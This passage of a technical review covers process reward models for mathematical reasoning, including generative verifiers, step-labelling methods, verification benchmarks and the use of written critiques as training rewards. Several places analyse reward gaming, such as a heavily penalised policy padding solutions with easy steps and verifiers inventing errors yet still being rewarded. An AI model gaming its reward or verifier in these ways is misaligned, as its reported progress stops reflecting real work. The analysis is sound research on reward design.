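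$$\hat r_t = P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{problem, steps } 1 \text{ to } t, \text{ critiques, code outputs}).$$

The model writes its critique before its verdict, so it can use intermediate results from the critique when it judges the step. A discriminative PRM scores the step in a single forward pass, so it can't first write out a calculation such as 90 − 86.

GenPRM critiques the steps in order, with its earlier critiques in context. ThinkPRM writes one long critique of every step so far, with a verdict in words after each. To get a score, Khalifa and colleagues append the question "Is the solution correct?" and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". ThinkPRM's score therefore applies to all the steps so far, not just the latest one.

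### Several critiques, or a longer one

Because the model samples its critiques, two runs on the same step can end in different verdicts. Zhao and colleagues reduce this randomness by averaging the scores from $N$ critiques:

$$\hat r_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{critique } i).$$

A step counts as wrong if the average "Yes" probability is below 0.5. For example, eight critiques of the shopper's faulty addition, 12 + 30 = 32, might give "Yes" probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.98, 0.03, 0.01, 0.97 and 0.01. The average is about 0.26, so the step counts as wrong even though two of the critiques missed the error.

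Averaging helps only when the verifier is right more often than it is wrong. A majority of seven independent critiques is right 87% of the time if each has a 70% chance of being right, but only 29% of the time if each has a 40% chance. The smallest GenPRM, with 1.5 billion parameters, shows both effects on ProcessBench. Using eight critiques instead of one raised its F1 on competition problems from 66.6 to 74.4, but lowered it on grade-school problems from 52.8 to 51.3. On the grade-school problems, it found only 37.0% of the first errors with one critique and 34.8% with eight.

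The other option is to make one critique longer. When ThinkPRM finishes, Khalifa and colleagues append a phrase such as "Let's verify again" and let it continue, for up to four rounds. Each round needs a different phrase, because the model repeated its previous text when given the same phrase twice. On 200 olympiad-level problems, ThinkPRM benefited more from the extra length than the same model did without the critique training. The untrained model's accuracy fell beyond 16,000 tokens. In a separate test of choosing among solutions with a fixed token budget, independent critiques worked only slightly better than repeated checking.

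### How Zhao and colleagues labelled the steps

Training GenPRM required examples with both a reliable label and a good critique for each step. Zhao and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH dataset, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then estimated the success rate after each step by Monte Carlo completion, with 128 completions per step for the hardest problems, 64 for most, and 32 for the easiest.

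Hard Monte Carlo labels miss errors that the completer sometimes repairs. Zhao's alternative, relative progress, compares the success rates before and after the step:

$$P_t = \frac{\text{success rate after step } t}{\text{success rate before step } t}.$$

The step is good if $P_t$ is at least 0.8. The table applies this rule to the shopper's problem, using the same invented completion counts as before and an initial success rate of 75%.

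| Step | Rate before | Rate after | Relative progress | Label at 0.8 | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 4 × 3 = 12 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1.17 | good | good |
| 2. 6 × 5 = 30 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 1.00 | good | good |
| 3. 12 + 30 = 32 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.14 | bad | good |
| 4. 50 − 32 = 18 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | bad | bad |

Relative progress identifies step 3 as the first error, while the hard label points to step 4.

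The threshold is below 1 because the success rates are estimates. Suppose a valid step leaves the true success rate at 50%, and each estimate uses 64 completions. By chance, the ratio will still fall below 0.8 about one time in ten, and below 1 nearly half the time. This may be why a threshold of 1 scored 72.3 on ProcessBench, while hard labels scored 73.2. The best threshold, 0.8, scored 75.2, while 0.1 and 0.5 both scored 73.5. Because these comparisons used ProcessBench itself, the two-point advantage over hard labels may partly come from picking the best of several settings.

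QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Qwen team, wrote the critiques. For each solution it produced an analysis and a code check of every step, then named the first wrong step or reported that there was none. If its verdict disagreed with the relative-progress label on even one step, Zhao and colleagues discarded the whole solution. This removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples. (The paper calls them problems, but they must be solutions, since there were only 7,500 problems.)

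Besides removing noise, this filter drops whole solutions when the two methods define a good step differently and so give different labels. Monte Carlo labels remain tied to the final answer, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes, whereas QwQ judges whether a step is valid. Their labels can therefore differ for a valid step that lowers the chance of success. The remaining labels should be unusually reliable, but GenPRM's training set probably contains few borderline steps.

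### What GenPRM gains from writing

The table shows results from Zhao's paper, averaged over the four parts of ProcessBench.

| PRM | Training examples | First errors found (%) | Correct solutions passed (%) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, verdict only | 23,000 | 50 | 76 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (classifier) | about 344,000 | 63 | 89 | 73.5 |
| GenPRM-7B, one critique | 23,000 | 69 | 84 | 75.2 |
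| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (classifier) | about 344,000 | 71 | 87 | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-7B, eight critiques | 23,000 | 74 | 89 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM-32B, eight critiques | 23,000 | 79 | 88 | 82.6 |

The verdict-only model learned to answer "Yes" or "No" from the same labelled steps, without any critiques. Writing one critique raised F1 by 15.2 points, and averaging over eight critiques added another 5.3.

The extra writing accounts for only part of those 15.2 points. GenPRM also learned from the reasoning of a much larger model, QwQ-32B, which generated its training critiques. Its starting model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, had already learned to reason at length before answering, so making it answer immediately takes away its main strength.

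With one critique, GenPRM beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a strong classifier of the same size, by only 1.7 points overall. It scored lower than the classifier on grade-school problems (78.7 against 82.4) but higher on the three harder sets. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model, beat both with a score of 87.9 using only a prompt, so GenPRM's main achievement was to give a small open model an ability that larger reasoning models already had.

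Zhao and colleagues also tested which parts of the critique matter, using eight critiques each time. A model trained to write only analyses scored 78.8, and one trained to write and run only code scored 69.6. The full GenPRM scored 80.5, or 79.9 when it wrote code but did not run it. Nearly all the gain therefore comes from written reasoning. One reason may be that written analysis can catch arithmetic mistakes without code. In Zhao's example of an ellipse problem, a solution rewrites 9 − 9/4 as 27/4 − 9/4, and GenPRM catches the mistake by redoing the subtraction in words. Code helps more when the analysis goes wrong, as it did with cos 86°.

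Critiques can also help a model correct its work. Zhao and colleagues had two models solve problems from four mathematics benchmarks, receive GenPRM's critiques of the steps it judged wrong, and try again. The table gives average accuracy.

| Source of the critiques | No revision | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solving model itself | 45.7 | 46.3 | 46.1 |
| Distilled R1, 7B | 45.7 | 46.8 | 47.2 |
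| GenPRM-7B | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.5 |

The first row shows that another attempt alone helps little. The second row uses a model of the same size and family as GenPRM but without the critique training, so general reasoning ability doesn't explain the result either. A critique can give a model an explanation of the error, whereas a classifier can only flag a step as probably wrong.

### ThinkPRM's thousand critiques

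Khalifa and colleagues tested whether a reasoning model needs much training to verify steps. They used QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier version of Zhao's critic, to write critiques of solutions from PRM800K, OpenAI's dataset of human step labels. They kept a critique only if it followed the required format, stayed under a length limit, and matched the human label on every step. They stopped at 1,000 critiques, which contain about 8,100 step verdicts, 92% of them "correct", and fine-tuned four reasoning models on these critiques.

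Without this training, the models often failed to give a usable verdict. They solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, kept repeating themselves, or ran out of tokens. On the two olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench, training reduced the share of unusable outputs from the 1.5-billion-parameter model from more than half to about 2%. Its F1 on the OlympiadBench part rose from 5.0 to 76.3. The critiques cannot have taught that much mathematics, so the model probably learned mainly how to finish a check and report the result.

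The 14-billion-parameter model improved from 72.8 to 87.3 on the same part. The 72.8 came from a prompt that asked for a single yes-or-no verdict. When the prompt also asked for the position of the first wrong step, the model scored 77.7 before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning added about 10 points to the score from the better prompt.

These scores are not comparable with GenPRM's. Khalifa and colleagues appear to score only the yes-or-no verdict on each solution, which is easier than naming the first wrong step. Their random baseline reaches 39.1 on OlympiadBench, far higher than random guesses at the first wrong step would score.

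With about 1% of the step labels in PRM800K, ThinkPRM beat a classifier trained on all 712,000 by up to 8 F1 points on ProcessBench. Both started from the same 14-billion-parameter model, but the classifier could not write anything before giving its score. This is strong evidence that a reasoning model needs few new labels to become a verifier, although much of the ability was already in the starting model.

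ThinkPRM also beat the classifier outside mathematics, although neither model had trained on other subjects. Khalifa and colleagues used both to choose among sampled answers. ThinkPRM led by 8 percentage points on 86 doctoral-level physics questions from the GPQA benchmark and by 4.5 points on 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. These leads are about seven questions and nine programs, so the exact margins are uncertain. They measured the physics lead with 32 candidate answers per question, the setting in which the classifier's accuracy dropped sharply.

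ThinkPRM still needs a few step labels. Khalifa and colleagues built a second training set by keeping any critique whose verdict on the last step matched the correctness of the final answer, whatever it said about the other steps. This gave 128,000 critiques, compared with 65,000 when every verdict had to match a human label. When they used the resulting verifiers to guide a search by repeatedly choosing the most promising partial solutions, the one trained on the larger set did substantially worse. A critique can blame the wrong step and still reach the right overall verdict, so filtering by outcomes leaves bad critiques in the data. Implicit PRMs have a similar problem, since outcome labels only weakly determine which step gets the blame.

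Khalifa and colleagues suggest filtering critiques with Monte Carlo labels when human labels are unavailable. Zhao and colleagues did something similar. Training on all 65,000 critiques instead of a smaller set improved results in mathematics but lowered them somewhat in other subjects.

### Weaknesses of written verdicts

Khalifa and colleagues found that ThinkPRM's scores cluster near 0 and 1. The critique usually determines the verdict before the model states it, so the probability of "yes" barely reflects how doubtful the case was. Many candidate solutions can then get nearly the same score. Averaging several critiques spreads the scores out somewhat, because a step that six of eight critiques accept gets about 0.75.

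They also found that once ThinkPRM has called a step wrong, it is more likely to call the following steps wrong. GenPRM also keeps earlier critiques in its context, so it may have the same problem. ProcessBench counts only the first error, so its scores miss part of this effect. The effect would do more harm in step-level credit, because if the verifier wrongly rejected the shopper's second multiplication, the valid steps after it could also lose reward.

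A verifier can also reach a correct verdict for a bad reason. Most benchmarks check only the verdict, so a verifier can score well with critiques that would mislead a person or a model trying to fix the solution. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes one remedy, used in DeepSeekMath-V2, in which a second verifier penalises critiques that invent errors.

In their main experiments, Zhao and Khalifa used the critiques to choose, search for or revise solutions, and did not train a policy on the scores. Such training would require new critiques for the solutions the policy produces in every round, and would reward the policy for writing steps that the verifier wrongly accepts.

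### Harder tests

ProcessBench contains solutions from 2024 models to problems that mostly have short answers. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which require proofs. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps. A step counts as wrong if it contains an error, depends on an earlier error or lacks adequate support. The 29 verifiers tested included prompted models that write critiques and several classifiers, but not GenPRM or ThinkPRM. The table gives F1 for identifying the first wrong step, calculated as on ProcessBench.

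| Verifier | Type | F1 on Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | prompted critic | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | prompted critic, open weights | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | prompted critic | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | classifier | 37.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | prompted critic, open weights | 34.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | prompted critic, open weights | 2.5 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the large classifier that GenPRM-7B narrowly beat, fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3. Llama-3.3-70B fell further, from 58.0 to 2.5, even though it wrote critiques. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker critics accept almost every step. In one case, Gemini claimed two expressions were equal for all inputs but had shown it for only one. The human grader rejected the step, but a 36-billion-parameter open model accepted it.

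More reasoning helped on these problems, but voting did not. When gpt-oss-20B used its highest reasoning setting instead of its lowest, its F1 for labelling individual steps rose from 59.7 to 70.9. A majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort critiques scored about the same as a single critique, although GenPRM gained five points from averaging on ProcessBench. A vote cannot recover an error that most critiques miss, and the results suggest that low-effort critiques of hard proofs tend to miss the same errors.

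In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on expert-graded olympiad proofs, asking only whether each proof was correct. Average balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on correct and flawed proofs, ranged from 76.6% for the open Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Smaller models lagged mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. They sometimes repeated a proof's faulty argument as if that were a check, or supplied a missing argument themselves and then approved the proof. Accuracy also depended heavily on the prompt. One that enforced strict step-by-step grading caused GPT-5.2 to reject so many correct proofs that its balanced accuracy dropped by 27.3%.

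Naik and colleagues used the second failure in a prompt that tells the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial. They combined seven specialised prompts of this kind with five runs of a general one, and accepted a proof if at least eight of the twelve verdicts were favourable. This raised the balanced accuracy of the open models by up to 9.1%. With an earlier set of twelve prompts, designed only to find errors, gpt-oss-120B found the right error in all but 3 of 140 flawed proofs, counting an error as found if any one prompt exposed it. However, some of those prompts rejected more than a third of correct proofs. The smaller models therefore seem able to find most errors, but have trouble identifying which proofs need closer checking.

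The newest results come from Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (*LeanPRM*, October 2026). They trained 4-billion-parameter models to write their reasoning and then label each step of a solution. One model's training labels came from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A language model wrote each step in both prose and Lean code, and the result of Lean's check on the code became the label for the prose. They trained a second model the same way on PRM800K's human labels. The table compares both models with prompted commercial models. The scores are F1 on ProcessBench and balanced accuracy for whole solutions on the other two benchmarks, where random guessing would score 50.

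| Verifier | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, human labels | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| 4B, Lean labels | 74.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 |

ProcessBench scores now barely distinguish these verifiers. A small model trained on human labels scores within two points of Claude Fable 5.1 on ProcessBench, but is 23 points behind on Hard2Verify and 28 behind on proofs from the International Mathematical Olympiad. GenPRM's score of 80.5 on ProcessBench is therefore weak evidence of how well it would judge hard proofs.

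The high scores on Hard2Verify should also be read cautiously, because judging a whole solution is easier than locating its first error. In Pandit's tests, GPT-5 reached 89.7% balanced accuracy on whole solutions but an F1 of 69.7 on first errors. LeanPRM's own benchmark of 200 proofs requires every step label to be right, and the four commercial models tested scored between 71.7% and 80.3%. Some of their apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. When Claude Opus 5 audited a sample from the training data, it judged 13 of 30 steps labeled as unjustified assumptions to be sound.

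Small verifiers remain weak even at the simpler task of choosing a proof. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had their models pick one of 16 attempts at each olympiad problem. The model trained on Lean labels picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time and the one trained on human labels 33.2%, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. The model trained on human labels accepted about 79% of the proofs, although only 30% were correct. A policy trained against such a verifier would often receive full reward for a flawed proof.

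## What happens when written critiques are used as training rewards?

GenPRM and ThinkPRM generate critiques of solutions from a fixed policy. Other teams have since trained the policy itself on written verdicts, which requires a formula for how a word such as "incorrect" should change the probability of particular tokens. The same critique can raise the probability of a step under one team's formula and lower it under another's.

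### From a verdict to an advantage

All of these methods go through the same operations:

1. Split the solution into steps, usually at line breaks or at tags that the policy has learned to write.
2. Have a language model read the solution and write a verdict on each step.
3. Turn the verdicts into numbers.
4. Combine the numbers with the outcome reward.
5. Give each token an advantage that depends on the step it belongs to.

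The simplest rule comes from Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*. Each token $t$ gets the reward

$$R_t = W_o\, r_o - W_p\, e_t,$$

where $r_o$ is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $e_t$ is 1 if the token belongs to a step judged wrong. The weights are $W_o = 2$ and $W_p = 1$. Subtracting the mean of all token rewards in the group and dividing by their standard deviation gives the advantage. The judge is an off-the-shelf model with 70 or 72 billion parameters, far larger than the policies it trains. It knows the correct final answer, and its prompt tells it not to reject a step merely for relying on an earlier mistake. It writes four critiques of each solution, and a vote decides which steps count as wrong.

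In TANGO, by Zha, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Tango*, the verifier learns alongside the policy. A solution with $K$ steps earns $+1/K$ for each step that the verifier accepts and $-1/K$ for each step that it rejects. With $r_k$ as the reward for step $k$, the advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t = (1-\alpha)\,A^{\text{out}} + \alpha \sum_{k:\ \text{step } k \text{ ends at or after } t} \frac{r_k - \text{mean}}{\text{std}},$$

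where $A^{\text{out}}$ is the usual outcome advantage, and the mean and standard deviation cover all step rewards in the group. As in PRIME, a token's advantage includes the rewards of later steps.

*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, July 2025) introduces TP-GRPO, a method for reasoning models that think at length before writing a short answer. In a correct solution, the judge looks for places where the policy signals a mistake (such as "wait"), traces the mistake back to its source, and marks the steps in between as wrong. It then merges neighbouring steps with the same verdict into one "thought". Each correct thought earns $+r$ at its end and each wrong one $-r$, except the last, which gets only the outcome advantage. Advantages again sum later rewards, but because correct and wrong thoughts alternate, these rewards cancel in pairs. If the last thought is correct,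 tokens in correct thoughts keep the advantage $A^{\text{out}}$ and tokens in wrong thoughts get $A^{\text{out}} - r$. The value of $r$ is a constant times the share of correct answers in the group, so mistakes on hard problems are penalized only lightly.

### One wrong step in a right answer

Suppose that one of the three right rollouts in the shopper's example makes the familiar mistake and then repairs it:

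1. Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12.
2. Six notebooks cost 6 × 5 = 30.
3. Together that makes 12 + 30 = 32.
4. Wait, 12 + 30 is 42, so the change is 50 − 42 = 8.

The other two correct rollouts contain no errors, and the fourth is the original incorrect one, where only step 3 is invalid. All have four steps of equal length, and the judge's verdicts are all correct. The table shows the advantages for the repaired solution, with TP-GRPO's constant set to 1 for illustration.

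| Step | Outcome reward alone | CAPO, $W_p = 1$ | CAPO, $W_p = 5$ | TANGO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | TANGO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | TP-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (valid) | +0.58 | +0.63 | +0.55 | +0.37 | −0.47 | +0.58 |
| 2 (valid) | +0.58 | +0.63 | +0.55 | +0.33 | −0.66 | +0.58 |
| 3 (wrong) | +0.58 | −0.38 | −1.91 | +0.29 | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| 4 (valid) | +0.58 | +0.63 | +0.55 | +0.56 | +0.48 | +0.58 |

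Outcome rewards reinforce the wrong addition as strongly as every other step. CAPO and TP-GRPO discourage it and leave the valid steps alone. TANGO still reinforces the wrong addition at $\alpha = 0.1$, but less strongly. At $\alpha = 0.5$, TANGO also penalises the two valid multiplications, because the bad verdict on step 3 counts against every earlier step.

CAPO's result also depends on the other rollouts. If the repaired solution were the only correct one of the four, and each of the others had one flagged step, the repaired solution's wrong step would get +0.77 and its valid steps +1.81. The policy would then learn to repeat the mistake, though less strongly than the valid steps.

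A large penalty causes a different problem, which is that avoiding errors matters more than reaching the answer. With $W_p = 5$, a valid step in the wrong answer gets only −0.43, while the repaired mistake gets −1.91. When Xie and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with penalties of 0.1, 1, 2 and 5, its averages on three mathematics benchmarks were 29.3%, 30.2%, 29.5% and 26.2%. (These are recalculated from the individual scores, because the paper's printed averages are three to four points lower.) Outcome rewards alone gave 28.8%. At the highest penalty, the model wrote longer solutions made of easy, correct steps, and its reward per token rose while its accuracy fell.

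### What the formulas reward on average

The example shows one group of rollouts. Over many groups, CAPO's penalty has a simple effect. Let $e_k$ be 1 if the judge rejects step $k$. Ignoring normalisation and clipping, and treating the way the policy continues afterwards as fixed, the average update from the penalty on that step is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-W_p\, e_k \sum_{t \in \text{step } k} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right] = -W_p\, \nabla \Pr(e_k = 1 \mid \text{earlier steps}).$$

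The policy learns to make a rejected step less likely at that point in the solution. This is step-level credit, but it doesn't account for how the step affects later ones.

The cancellation argument from PRIME also applies to TANGO, though less exactly, because TANGO's verifier reads the whole solution before judging any step. To the extent that the verdicts on earlier steps depend only on earlier text, they act as a baseline and cancel out on average. This leaves roughly a second score for the whole solution, based on the share of steps that the verifier accepts.

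TANGO's normalisation also creates an incentive based on length. Zha and colleagues divide by $K$ to avoid favouring a particular number of steps, but subtracting the group mean from every step reward reintroduces a preference. In a group of four correct answers without errors, three with four steps and one with eight, each step earns 0.25 in the short answers and 0.125 in the long one, and the mean is 0.2. Every step of the long answer is therefore below average, and its normalised rewards add up to −9.8, compared with +3.3 for each short answer. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the first step of the long answer gets an advantage of −0.98, even though the answer is valid. The effect is smaller when the verdicts vary more, and it reverses when the verifier rejects most steps.

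In all three formulas, the verdict measures only whether a step is valid, so adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time would get the same verdict as pairing them. Zhang defines a step's credit as the difference in expected reward between taking that step and taking a stated alternative from the same point. By this definition, a judge's verdict is only a proxy for credit until someone compares it with measurements of that difference, and none of the three papers reports such a comparison.

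### What training on verdicts gained

The table compares average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. The benchmark sets differ between papers, so scores can only be compared within a row. The CAPO paper doesn't list scores for the instruction-tuned models its Llama policies started from.

| Method | Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome reward alone | With step verdicts | Gain over outcome reward |
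|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TANGO with GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.8 | 37.0 | 46.1 | 9.1 |
| CAPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3 | 31.2 | 34.8 | 3.6 |
| CAPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.9 | 28.8 | 30.5 | 1.7 |
| CAPO | Llama-3-3B | not listed | 21.6 | 23.7 | 2.1 |
| CAPO | Llama-3-1B | not listed | 13.4 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| TP-GRPO | R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 48.1 | 49.6 | 50.1 | 0.5 |
| TP-GRPO | R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 63.8 | 65.3 | 67.2 | 1.9 |

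TANGO's gain is by far the largest. Zha and colleagues report no repeated training runs, but they found similar gains with two other algorithms, RLOO (37.2 to 46.7) and REINFORCE++ (37.1 to 46.9). The competition sets are small (the gain on the 2025 AIME is three problems), but accuracy also rose by about seven points on the 500 MATH problems and on OlympiadBench, which is too much to attribute to chance. With GRPO, TANGO took 60 policy updates to match what outcome rewards achieved in 200. It also raised the average on four benchmarks outside mathematics from 57.6% to 61.1%.

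The written critiques may explain only a small part of this gain. Zha and colleagues trained PRIME from the same base model on the same data, and it averaged 44.8%. If that run lasted 200 steps, as another comparison in the paper suggests, implicit rewards alone produced most of TANGO's lead over outcome rewards. TANGO reached 49.5% with another 100 steps.

TANGO's verifier was not very accurate either. It started as an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and reached an F1 of 43.9 on ProcessBench. The paper calls this the best result among models of its size, but its table leaves out Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores 73.5. A small experiment suggests that poor verdicts can still do harm. Zha and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to join the last letters of a list of words, a task in which a program can check every step. With a frozen, inaccurate verifier, accuracy stayed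 flat for the first 20 steps and ended below that of outcome rewards alone, but it ended above when the verifier kept learning. In the main experiments, the verifier trained for 40 steps before its verdicts counted. $\alpha$ then shrank from its starting value (0.1 for GRPO) to 0.001 during training, partly to limit reward hacking, so the verdicts had most of their influence early on.

CAPO's results are harder to interpret because its baseline barely learned. Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards did not improve the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and made the smaller one slightly worse. The learning rate may have been too low. For the larger model, it was $2 \times 10^{-8}$, a fiftieth of TANGO's. CAPO shows that step verdicts can improve a model where outcome rewards do not, but a better-tuned baseline might have done as well.

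About half of the gain on the larger Qwen model comes from the 30 AIME problems, and the whole gain on Llama-3-3B comes from the AMC competition set. Xie and colleagues say they averaged results over three runs but don't specify whether they repeated the training or only the evaluation. Some AIME scores, such as 10.8%, cannot be averages of three attempts at each of the 30 problems.

For each CAPO policy, the table uses the better of two voting rules, majority (at least two of four critiques) and unanimity. Majority voting did better on the larger Qwen and Llama models, and unanimity on the smaller ones. On the larger Qwen model, a third rule, which counts a step as wrong if any critique rejects it, scored slightly higher than both, at 35.0%. With a single critique, the larger Llama model scored 20.6%, below the 21.6% from outcome rewards. More critiques generally seem to help. On the smaller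 Qwen model, raising the number from two to eight increased average accuracy outside mathematics from 33.2% to 35.0%.

The main claim for TP-GRPO is that it learns from less data. The smaller model needed 140 updates to pass a baseline trained for 850, and the larger one needed 214 to pass a baseline trained for 400. But He and colleagues discarded every solution that received no process reward, and the update counts exclude the work of sampling and judging them. They also chose the 140-step version of the smaller model after seeing its benchmark scores, including a weak result on the 2025 AIME at a later step. The paper reports no repeated training runs. More than half of the larger model's 1.9-point gain comes from the 2025 AIME, with five attempts at each problem.

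TP-GRPO collects solutions in large batches, so the policy trains partly on text from an older version of itself, which usually hurts performance. As a control, He and colleagues trained the smaller model this way with outcome rewards alone. It averaged 39.2% on three competition sets after 950 updates, compared with 40.9% for TP-GRPO. The large batches therefore don't explain the gain, but the filter still might. Training with outcome rewards on the same filtered solutions would separate the effect of the filter from that of the verdicts.

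The quality of the judge made little difference to TP-GRPO. Replacing the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 4-billion-parameter one lowered the average on four benchmarks from 51.6% to 51.3%, compared with 49.3% for the untrained policy. One reason is that this judge doesn't have to solve the problem. In right solutions, it follows up mistakes that the policy has already admitted. In wrong solutions, it compares the thinking with the final written answer instead of looking for errors. Steps that reappear in the answer keep the full penalty, and abandoned ideas get an advantage of zero. In the shopper's wrong solution, both valid multiplications would still get the full penalty because they are part of the answer. He and colleagues accept this as a compromise between penalising every token and needing a judge that can locate the error.

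### One model as solver and critic

In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to write a short critique and a score of 0 or 1 after each of its own steps. They first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 5,000 solutions with critiques by GPT-5, then used reinforcement learning. The model gets one reward for a right final answer and another if its last critique is correct about whether that answer is right. The critique reward applies only to critique tokens, so the reasoning gets no step-level credit, even though the model scores every step.

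Training raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.2% to 48.4%. The paper doesn't report a score for a model trained on outcome rewards alone, so this gain can't be attributed to the critiques. The trained model scored about the same (48.5%) when it solved problems without critiques.

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues do use the verdicts as step rewards, adding up the normalised scores of later steps much as TANGO does. Accuracy rose from 48.4% to 49.6%, while the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 67.6% to 67.1%. They don't consider this a robust gain, and the scores on individual test sets support that view. Scores on AIME and AMC, the two smallest sets, rose by 2.5 and 3.7 points, but the average over the three larger sets did not change. All these results come from one training run.

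The formula may be part of the problem. Solutions in this experiment have about 250 short steps, and the model approves about 77% of them. The normalised step rewards of a solution with 87% approval add up to about 59. At the weight of 0.5 that Xu and colleagues used, the verdicts give its first step an advantage of about 30, while the outcome advantage in a group of eight can't exceed 2.65. The policy would learn mostly to write steps that it will approve. TANGO's division by $K$ wouldn't prevent this, because it also shrinks the standard deviation by about the same factor. TANGO's much smaller and shrinking $\alpha$ limits this effect.

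### Checking the critiques themselves

TANGO's verifier and the critic in *Stepwise Think-Critique* are both trained on whether their final verdict matches the known result, so a bad critique can earn full reward. The appendix of *RL Tango* contains an example. The policy has to count the integers $n$ for which a formula involving $\log n$ is real, and it gives a wrong answer. Its first serious error is in step 12, where it gets a sign wrong for $\log n$ between 0 and 1. The verifier rejects step 11, which only lists the intervals to examine, because it mistakes this range of $\log n$ for a range of $n$ and objects that no integer lies between 0 and 1. It rejects step 12 for the same reason. Its overall verdict, "incorrect", is right, so the critique would earn the full correctness reward even though it would penalise the policy for step 11, which is valid.

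In November 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for writing mathematical proofs. Its verifier reads a proof, lists the problems it finds, and gives a score of 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor gaps, or 0 if it has a serious flaw. Human experts scored a set of proofs, and the verifier's reward depended on how close its scores came to theirs. With this reward alone, the verifier could invent flaws in a bad proof and still be rewarded for the right score. DeepSeek therefore trained another model, a meta-verifier, to rate whether the listed problems exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of critiques on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate.

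The policy then trains on the verifier's scores. After each proof it also writes an evaluation of its own work, and its reward is

$$R = 0.76\, R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\, R_{\text{self}},$$

provided that the output follows the required format. $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_{\text{self}}$ is high if the policy's score for itself agrees with the verifier's and the meta-verifier finds its self-evaluation sound. A policy that writes a seriously flawed proof and admits it can earn up to 0.24, whereas claiming that the proof is perfect earns nothing. This gives it a reason to look for flaws and fix them before it finishes.

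DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards the output as a whole. Its critiques discuss particular steps, but training reduces them to one number and gives every token the same advantage. The reward is therefore a generative outcome reward and provides no step-level credit.

### Where no final answer can be checked

For problems with a known answer, an outcome verifier already provides a reward signal using very little compute, and written verdicts only refine it. A proof has no final answer to compare, and a formal checker such as Lean can help only if someone translates the proof into code, so without a learned judge there may be no reward at all.

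DeepSeekMath-V2 is the best evidence that such a judge can support training at scale. Using a lot of computation at test time, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students. Much of that performance comes from writing, checking and revising many proofs, so these scores don't measure the effect of the training reward alone.

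Step-level credit could be especially useful for proofs. A long proof with one serious gap may get a score of 0, which counts against its sound steps too, whereas CAPO's formula could penalise just the gap. But CAPO's judge was given the correct answer, which Xie and colleagues say makes errors much easier to locate, and a judge of proofs doesn't have that help. TANGO, CAPO, TP-GRPO and *Stepwise Think-Critique* all trained on problems with known answers, so their results don't show whether step verdicts would improve on a single score per proof. A direct test would train the same proof-writing model twice with the same verifier, once on the verifier's overall score alone and once with an added penalty on the steps the verifier rejects.

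## What do the newer step rewards cost?

DeepSeek rejected process rewards partly because their benefits did not justify the extra computation. Papers on newer step rewards often claim to reduce one requirement, such as the number of labels. These rewards have four requirements in total, and the last recurs for every rollout in training.

| Cost | Outcome reward alone | Discriminative PRM | Implicit PRM | Generative PRM |
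|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | known answers or code tests | a human judgement or many completions for every step | known answers or code tests | usually some step labels |
| Preparing data | none | sampling solutions to label | none if the PRM learns from the policy's rollouts | sampling solutions, writing critiques, discarding bad ones |
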